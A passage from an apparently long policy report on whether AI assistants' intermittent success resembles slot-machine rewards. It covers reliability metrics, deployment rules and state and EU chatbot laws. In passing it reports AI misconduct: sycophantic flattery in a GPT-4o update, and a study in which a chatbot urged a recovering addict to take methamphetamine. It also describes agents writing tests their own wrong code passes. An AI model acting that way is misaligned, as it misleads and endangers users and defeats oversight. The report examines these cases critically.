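OpenAI also promised in January not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and a company whose ad revenue is growing this fast will be tempted to break the promise. But it could increase time spent through friendlier answers or more follow-up questions, without making the assistant less reliable. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* warns that training a model to earn ad revenue could put profit ahead of accuracy. But an assistant that consistently favoured advertisers would be predictably biased.

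### Which success rate companies report

Companies could also favour erratic assistants without meaning to if they choose models by their best results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For a task with success rate p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

Two assistants with the same average can look very different on these measures.

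| Assistant | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The erratic and consistent assistants would have the same average score, but a developer choosing between them would pick the erratic one based on pass@5 and the consistent one based on pass^5.

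Pass@k has legitimate uses. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that when pass@k is much higher than the average success rate, the model can find solutions that it doesn't find consistently. Developers may then train the model further to make those solutions more likely, although pass@k doesn't predict how well that training will work. Pass@k also suits programmers whose tests can identify the one good attempt.

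*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) says the whole industry relies on pass@k, a measure it calls "dangerously misleading" for agents that work unsupervised. It cites an agent that succeeded at least once in three tries on 97% of tasks but succeeded three times in a row on only about 34%. The paper presents these figures as empirical results, but they match the calculated rates for an agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each try at every task, so they may come from a worked example.

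Real agents fail more on some tasks than on others, so the formulas overstate how much their results vary. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), one model completed 81.6% of simulated retail customer-service tasks on a single try and 56.1% four times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 44%.

Many agents still have a large gap between the share of tasks they solve at least once in several tries and the share they solve every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, scores generally fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three tries instead of at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three tries and 31.2% every time. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero. The model was consistent there because it always failed,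 so a narrow gap is worth having only when the success rate is high.

Anthropic's system card gives averages over five attempts for Mythos 5 unless it specifies otherwise, which doesn't support the accusation that developers mainly report their best attempts. One exception is a set of 17 engineering problems that allow up to 20 hours each, where the benchmark ranks models by both their average and their best result in five attempts. This is only one developer's practice, but it covers some of the most capable models on sale.

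An average score avoids exaggerating a model's best results, but it doesn't show how consistent the model is. Mythos 5 averaged 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real programming problems. If its five attempts at each task were independent, its chance of succeeding all five times on a typical task could be anywhere from 33% to 80%. A customer deciding how much of the model's work to check would want to know the actual figure. Anthropic ran every task five times, so it could publish that figure with little extra work.

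### Training on approval

Thomas's point about tuning models to please people concerns a common stage of training in which developers reward answers that people prefer. *SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, blames this training for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It argues that the training puts pleasant short-term interactions ahead of people's long-term wellbeing.

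The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later because it was too flattering. The committee quotes a user who told the chatbot about stopping medication and having a spiritual awakening. The chatbot replied that it was proud of them.

Training on approval should make an AI assistant's answers more consistently pleasing, whereas a slot machine depends on losing spins. Suppose people rate a pleasing answer 9 out of 10 and a disappointing one 4. A model that always pleases averages 9, while one that pleases half the time averages 6.5. Training that raises the average rating therefore removes the disappointing answers.

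Variation could survive such training if developers rewarded a later outcome, such as whether the user returns the next day, and if unpredictable answers brought people back. The gambling research only weakly supports the second condition. The GPT-4o update doesn't fit that account either, since people complained that it praised nearly everything.

A model can still learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which the committee cites, researchers gave a chatbot the story of Pedro, a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, and it urged him to take a small dose to get through the week. A chatbot that adapts to information about each user may give different users very different advice, yet each of them would find it reliably agreeable.

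Steady approval could make errors harder to notice, though. If an assistant sounds equally warm about good and bad ideas, its tone doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt, unlike the confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Thomas's comparison with losses disguised as wins therefore fits training on approval better than the idea of unpredictable rewards does.

OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that too much flattery can be bad for business, at least once it becomes public. OpenAI might have kept a milder version that drew no complaints. Users who rate answers one at a time can also approve of an answer they would reject if they knew it was wrong.

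### Companion apps

Deliberate surprises are more plausible in apps that sell companionship, such as Replika and Character.ai. A companion can pleasantly surprise a user without answering a request correctly, so a developer can easily choose when the surprise arrives.

The July 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The committee's example is a chatbot sending an unprompted "I miss you" to someone who has stopped using it.

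Companion apps have a fairly clear incentive to message their users. They typically charge $10 to $20 a month for extra features, and Replika charges for some types of relationship, such as partner or spouse. A short message costs almost nothing to send and may stop a user from cancelling. A wrong answer to a tax question is much less likely to keep a user subscribed.

However, an "I miss you" message is a poor example of a variable reward. A slot machine gives its reward after the player acts, but this message follows inactivity, and an app could send it after exactly 24 hours of silence every time. It may still be manipulative, because it makes a lonely person feel guilty for leaving. The committee provides neither the rules that determine when messages go out nor company tests comparing random and fixed timing, and investigators would need one or the other to show that unpredictability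 was part of the design.

Heavy use doesn't prove that variability keeps people engaged. The committee cites an estimate that the average Character.ai user spends around two hours a day on it, but people could spend that long with a companion because it is always attentive.

Trade groups objected that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot would also cover general-purpose assistants. The committee replied that people form attachments to general-purpose assistants too, and mentioned a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after asking it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. Uncertain affection may have been part of the appeal, but she had requested it. She may also use the same assistant for work, so a company's incentives may depend on the conversation as well as the product.

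### Why companies would want consistency

Customers say they want reliable tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking for errors, was the most common concern about AI. A company that solved this problem would have an obvious selling point.

People may not pay for what they say they want. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids barely changed with the tool's failure rate. If ordinary consumers value reliability that little, a company gains little by improving it. Business customers have more reason to care, because they can measure error rates across thousands of jobs and must handle complaints from their own customers.

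Developers also help businesses find failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to test agents before release, and warns that teams without good tests discover problems only when users do. This advice would be odd from a company that hoped to profit from hidden unreliability. It also fits a commercial motive, however, since customers who trust their tests may buy more.

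Despite this competition, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found only small gains in overall reliability across 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. Models had become better at stating how confident they should be and at obeying rules, which the paper takes as a sign that developers had worked on those problems. Consistency between runs had improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

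This pattern fits the explanation that variability is an accidental by-product of building more capable models, and that companies have given low priority to removing it. Deliberate design fits less well, because the three companies' models were similarly reliable, and it would be surprising if all three had separately added the same amount of unpredictability. However, the study used only two sets of tasks, and its newest models date from mid-2026.

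The pressure to improve should grow as companies sell agents that work unsupervised. Programming assistants became popular despite their errors partly because a person usually reviews the code before using it. The paper points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. A company that wants to sell an agent to handle refunds overnight will have to fix errors that, in a programming assistant, it could leave for the programmer to catch.

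## Rules for deploying assistants

Developers and employers can reduce the harm from intermittent success without waiting for more consistent models, by setting rules for what users see, what they must check and when an agent has to stop. Researchers have tested few of these rules on people doing real work with assistants, so the case for most of them rests on the experiments and models described so far.

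### Telling users when an answer was wrong

People can't learn how reliable an assistant is if they never find out which answers were wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record changed how much people relied on the adviser only when they learned the correct answers. A company could give its programmers similar feedback by notifying them when a bug is traced to an AI-written change they accepted.

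Most of the work is in finding the errors, which an employer can limit by checking a random sample. If an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong, an audit of 200 answers will usually estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points. At five minutes an answer, this takes about 17 hours, or 50 minutes each for a team of 20. A random sample also avoids the inflated estimate of accuracy that users form when they count missed errors as successes. But the audit gives only one average across all kinds of work, and equally precise figures for five kinds would take five times as long.

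Many people will ignore such a figure, because participants in the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed usually didn't change their ratings after seeing a result. A good record can also make the next mistake more convincing. An audit would therefore be more useful if it also described the errors, for example by reporting that 4 of 40 meeting summaries left out an objection.

### Confidence signals and declining to answer

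In the earlier example, the assistant gets 70 of 100 requests right. If the user has time to check 30 answers, checking at random catches 9 of the 30 errors on average. If a confidence score flags 30 answers and 20 of them are wrong, checking those catches 20 errors. That is more than twice as many, even though the score misses 10 errors and flags 10 correct answers.

Developers should test whether a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones before they display it. Li and Steyvers found that people could learn to use even an overconfident score, but Xu and colleagues found that a real model was about equally confident when right and when wrong. Such a score could lead people to skip checks they need.

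The assistant could also decline to answer the 30 flagged requests. It would then be right on 86% of the requests it answered, but the user would lose 10 correct answers. If a refusal is worth nothing to the user, a correct answer is worth v and a wrong answer the user accepts does harm c, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(v + c). If the harm is four times the value of a correct answer, the threshold is 80%. Restaurant suggestions and drug doses need different thresholds, so employers should be able to set them. When answers are easy to check, it is usually better to show a doubtful one with a warning than to withhold it.

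### Showing where the assistant works

A developer or employer could also tell users which kinds of requests the assistant handles well. Users often fail to work out which these are by themselves, even when an engineer could describe them. In Gans's model, this information can make a tool valuable to someone who would otherwise be right to refuse it.

Testing takes the most work. Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant gets at least 95% of one kind of request right takes 59 tests with no errors. For 20 kinds of request, that is 1,180 tests, and an update to the model could make the results obsolete. This much testing is realistic for an assistant that processes the same few kinds of invoice for an office all year, but not for a general-purpose assistant that people ask about anything.

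The list should state the model's version and a date, and users should treat any task not on it as untested. The list could create the abstention trap that Gans describes, in which people keep avoiding tasks that the assistant has since learned to do, so whoever maintains it should retest some of the excluded tasks after each update.

### Checking before accepting

A required check can stop an error even if the user trusts the assistant too much or is in a hurry. But it takes reviewers' time, which was already short at the company He and colleagues studied.

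A team with 10 hours a week for reviews can properly review 40 changes if each review takes 15 minutes. If agents produce 120 changes a week, a rule that a person must review every change leaves 5 minutes for each, and the reviews may become a formality. The team would do better to give the 40 riskiest changes a proper review and rely on automated tests for the rest. If none of the 120 is safe to accept on tests alone, the agents should stop once 40 are waiting for review.

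The check should also be independent of the assistant. An agent that misunderstands a request may write the wrong program and then write tests that it passes. Checking with a second AI model may not help much, since Iyengar found that wrong answers often got past most of the AI judges on a panel.

### Publishing consistency as well as averages

Developers should publish the share of tasks that a model solves on every attempt and the share it never solves, alongside its average score. Customers can use the first figure to judge how much supervision the model needs and the second to judge how often retrying is pointless. Developers that already run each task several times can report both figures with almost no extra work.

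With 100 tasks, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Repeating an identical prompt also understates how much results will vary for users, because they word their requests differently.

Ordinary consumers may largely ignore information about failure rates, since bids changed only slightly with those rates in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues. Business customers have more use for the information. They also need notice when a developer changes a model or its safeguards, because their experience of the old version may no longer apply.

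### Interrupting failed retries

An assistant could suggest stopping after several failed attempts, but no single limit suits everyone. In the formal model with half an hour at stake, users of a 90% assistant should give up after 2 failures and users of a 30% assistant after 6.

A company with enough usage data could show users how often similar requests succeeded after the same number of failures. This would help because someone who doesn't know the odds can reasonably keep trying for a long time. The company would have to recognise failures, which is easy when a test fails and much harder when a user rewords a question.

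The assistant should also warn users when an output passes only after repeated failures. In the earlier example of an imperfect check, an output that first passed on the sixth attempt was wrong 82% of the time. A programmer who finally gets a passing patch after an hour probably wants to stop working, but has more reason than usual to read the patch.

The evidence for such a prompt is theoretical, because none of the experiments with assistants tested one. Companies that charge per attempt would also lose some revenue from it. An agent that retries overnight needs a firm limit on attempts or spending, because nobody is there to read the prompt.

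### Not celebrating unverified work

An agent that ends every job with a green tick and a cheerful summary gives the same signal whether or not the work is right. Similarly, the flight simulator's green "OK" light stayed on when the system missed a fault. In gambling research, people overestimated how often they had won when losses were celebrated. Changing the sounds corrected this only sometimes, so removing the tick may not be enough.

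When a coding agent finishes a task, it should report what it checked instead of celebrating, for example "12 existing tests passed; the new payment page has no tests." The software should take this information from the test log, because a model's own summary can be wrong. This change has little downside, though some users will find the product less pleasant.

### Whether reliability breeds complacency

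The main objection to making assistants steadier and more reliable is that people will stop checking them. The 1993 flight-simulator experiment seems to support making a tool worse. People whose system alternated between good and bad periods missed about 8 faults, compared with about 13 for people whose system was steadily good.

However, people whose system was consistently bad let about 47 through, so frequent failures alone did not keep them alert. Making an assistant fail more often would add errors and probably do little to make users more vigilant.

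Even if extra errors made users more careful, the effect would have to be implausibly large to reduce the number of errors they miss. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and users catch a third of the errors, missing errors in 3.3% of answers. Doubling the error rate to 10% would help only if users then caught more than two-thirds of the errors, and they would have many more to repair. If a required check can get users to catch two-thirds of the errors while the error rate stays at 5%, they miss errors in only 1.7% of answers.

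Complacency is most dangerous when an assistant gets only slightly better. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8% while the share of errors that users catch falls from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors rise from 4% to 6.4% of answers. But if the error rate falls to 2%, uncaught errors can't exceed 2% of answers, even if nobody checks. An employer should therefore keep checking after an upgrade until an audit shows that the remaining errors cost less than the checking.

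An employer could plant known errors in a reviewer's queue without making the assistant worse, as long as the software removed them before anyone used the work. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and then notifies the screener that they were fake. Planted errors would take up some of the reviewer's time, and ones that were too obvious would teach people to look for the wrong thing.

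### How an assistant should describe its own reliability

Many assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

Developers set more ambitious aims in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that followed this ranking would have a reason to hedge only where it was likely to be wrong, because hedging a right answer would lower its rank.

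A model can follow these instructions and still mislead people if its stated confidence has little to do with its accuracy. Users can judge its reliability better from a test result, such as "This model got 6 of 50 date conversions wrong," than from "I'm fairly confident." An assistant should also recheck an answer when a user challenges it and explain what it found. If it backs down from a right answer, the user gets false feedback about its reliability.

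Anthropic's constitution also contrasts Claude with products designed to hold people's attention, and says people should return to Claude for the value it provides, not out of compulsion. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. This test distinguishes well between useful dependence and overreliance. A programmer might endorse relying on an assistant for code that a test suite can check, but would hardly endorse accepting errors without noticing them.

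OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec in October 2025 to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. Documents like the Model Spec govern what a model says and does in a conversation, but the company decides on notifications, prices and advertisements. Instructions about engagement also cannot make the quality of a model's answers consistent.

### Laws against unpredictable rewards

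California was early to consider regulating reward schedules in chatbots. Drafts of its companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use in general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 28 draft, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), explains the clause as a response to the chatbots' addictive nature. It quotes a supporting letter from California paediatricians, who argued that other digital products had long used "variable reward" mechanisms to increase engagement. The quoted passage offers no evidence that chatbots do the same.

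The draft clause did not require intent. Read literally, it could have covered intermittent success itself, because a user who gets a good answer after two tries one day and five the next has received a reward "after an inconsistent number of actions". Operators could not have prevented this entirely, although the duty to take reasonable steps might have required little of them.

California's October 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), has no clause on rewards. The Senate committee had warned that an earlier draft's ban on rewards raised free-speech issues, which may have contributed to the ban's removal. The law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

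Other states then adopted narrower versions. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* identifies five states whose laws restrict rewards. The restrictions, which protect only minors, are in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540*, the Nebraska Legislature's *LB525* (2026), the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* and an act of the Iowa Legislature.

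| Legislature | Rewards covered | Purpose the operator must have | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Legislative Assembly | Rewards or affirmations, "on a variable schedule or otherwise" | Reinforcing behaviour or maximising time spent | January 2027 |
| Georgia General Assembly | Variable or unpredictable rewards | Increasing engagement | July 2027 |
| Nebraska Legislature, Idaho Legislature and Iowa Legislature | Points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals | Encouraging more engagement | July 2027 |

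An app that gave a teenager a badge after every tenth message to keep them chatting would probably break Oregon's law but not Nebraska's, because the badge would be predictable. Oregon's approach fits the evidence better, since experiments have not shown that unpredictable rewards keep people engaged much more than predictable ones do. Oregon's law also covers affirmations, so it could apply to praise. Nebraska's would be harder to apply to praise, because a compliment is hard to describe as a reward similar to points.

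Penalties also vary by state. Nebraska caps civil penalties at $500,000 per operator. Georgia allows up to $10,000 per knowing violation and counts each day and each affected user separately, so a feature shown to 1,000 minors for 30 days could in theory cost an operator $300 million.

Colorado's position is less clear. An April version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) barred giving minors points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals." The governor signed the act on May 29. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes a ban on points or rewards that encourage engagement and does not mention timing. If the ban is that broad, it would also cover the predictable badge.

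Illinois's SB 3262, the *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act*, is the bill that draws most directly on psychology. It would bar rewards or affirmations on a "variable ratio or variable interval reinforcement schedule" when their purpose is to maximise engagement time. Read strictly, this wording would exclude the random-ratio schedule that slot machines use, though a court would probably not read it so narrowly. The bill covers adults as well as minors, but adults could choose to turn such features on. An application would also be presumed to be a companion if it remembers a user's past conversations, so the bill could cover many general-purpose assistants.

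The bill has not made much progress. LegiList's *Companion AI Protection Act* (2026) lists it as in committee, with its latest action on May 22. In late August, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) did not list it among the bills that had passed at least one chamber. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act*, has nearly the same clause as Nebraska's law.

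Some state laws on engagement focus on techniques other than reward schedules. According to Protzmann, Washington and Connecticut restrict techniques such as excessive praise and pretending to be hurt when a user wants to leave. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's law as more prescriptive than Oregon's or California's, partly because of its rules on engagement. These restrictions fit the evidence on companion apps, where steady approval and guilt are easier to document than a variable reward schedule.

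### What the reward clauses miss

The five laws would do little about the problem programmers describe when they compare assistants to slot machines. These programmers are mostly adults, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most enacted laws exclude business productivity, research and developer tools. Nebraska's definition is broad enough to cover a general chatbot that a 16-year-old uses for homework, but the clause would still apply only to points and similar rewards.

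Even there, the intent requirement excludes uneven answers. A chatbot that solves one algebra problem and gets the next wrong is not rewarding the student to prolong the session, and its developer would very likely prefer it to solve both. To use these clauses against uneven quality, a prosecutor would need evidence that the company had kept quality uneven to increase use, and no such evidence has come to light.

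If a law against unpredictable success did not require intent, it would apply to every assistant on the market, and a company could comply by making its product fail consistently. Rules on disclosure and checking would handle unintended errors better, because a company can follow them with the models it already has.

### Automation bias and addictive design in EU law

The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee these systems to remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires the systems to perform consistently and their instructions to state how accurate they are.

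Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so making overseers aware of the bias may change very little unless they also have time and a way to check the assistant's output. The act also doesn't classify most everyday uses of assistants, including ordinary programming and writing, as high-risk.

The EU is dealing with addictive design separately. The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law identified it as a problem, and the Commission then began preparing a Digital Fairness Act. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. These features hold attention by removing points where a person might stop. An agent that is always ready for another prompt may do the same, whether or not it is reliable.

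### What gambling regulators do

Gambling rules specify what a machine may display in more detail than chatbot laws do. Queensland, for example, bans near misses that are deliberately built into gaming machines. Regulators can enforce this ban because they can inspect a game's design and calculate how often each combination should appear, whereas nobody can list a language model's possible answers in this way. The evidence that near misses prolong play is mixed, so even in gambling the case for the ban depends more on fairness to players than on proven effects.

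A British rule would transfer better. Since October 2021, the Gambling Commission has barred online slots from using sounds or images to celebrate a payout that is no larger than the bet. To enforce this, the regulator only has to compare the payout with the bet. It doesn't have to prove why the company added the sounds or images, or that they kept anyone playing.

A similar rule for assistants would bar products from marking unchecked work as verified or successfully completed. An inspector could give an agent a task that has no tests and see whether a green tick appears. The rule would cover adult users and programming tools, and nobody would have to prove that the company intended to addict its users.
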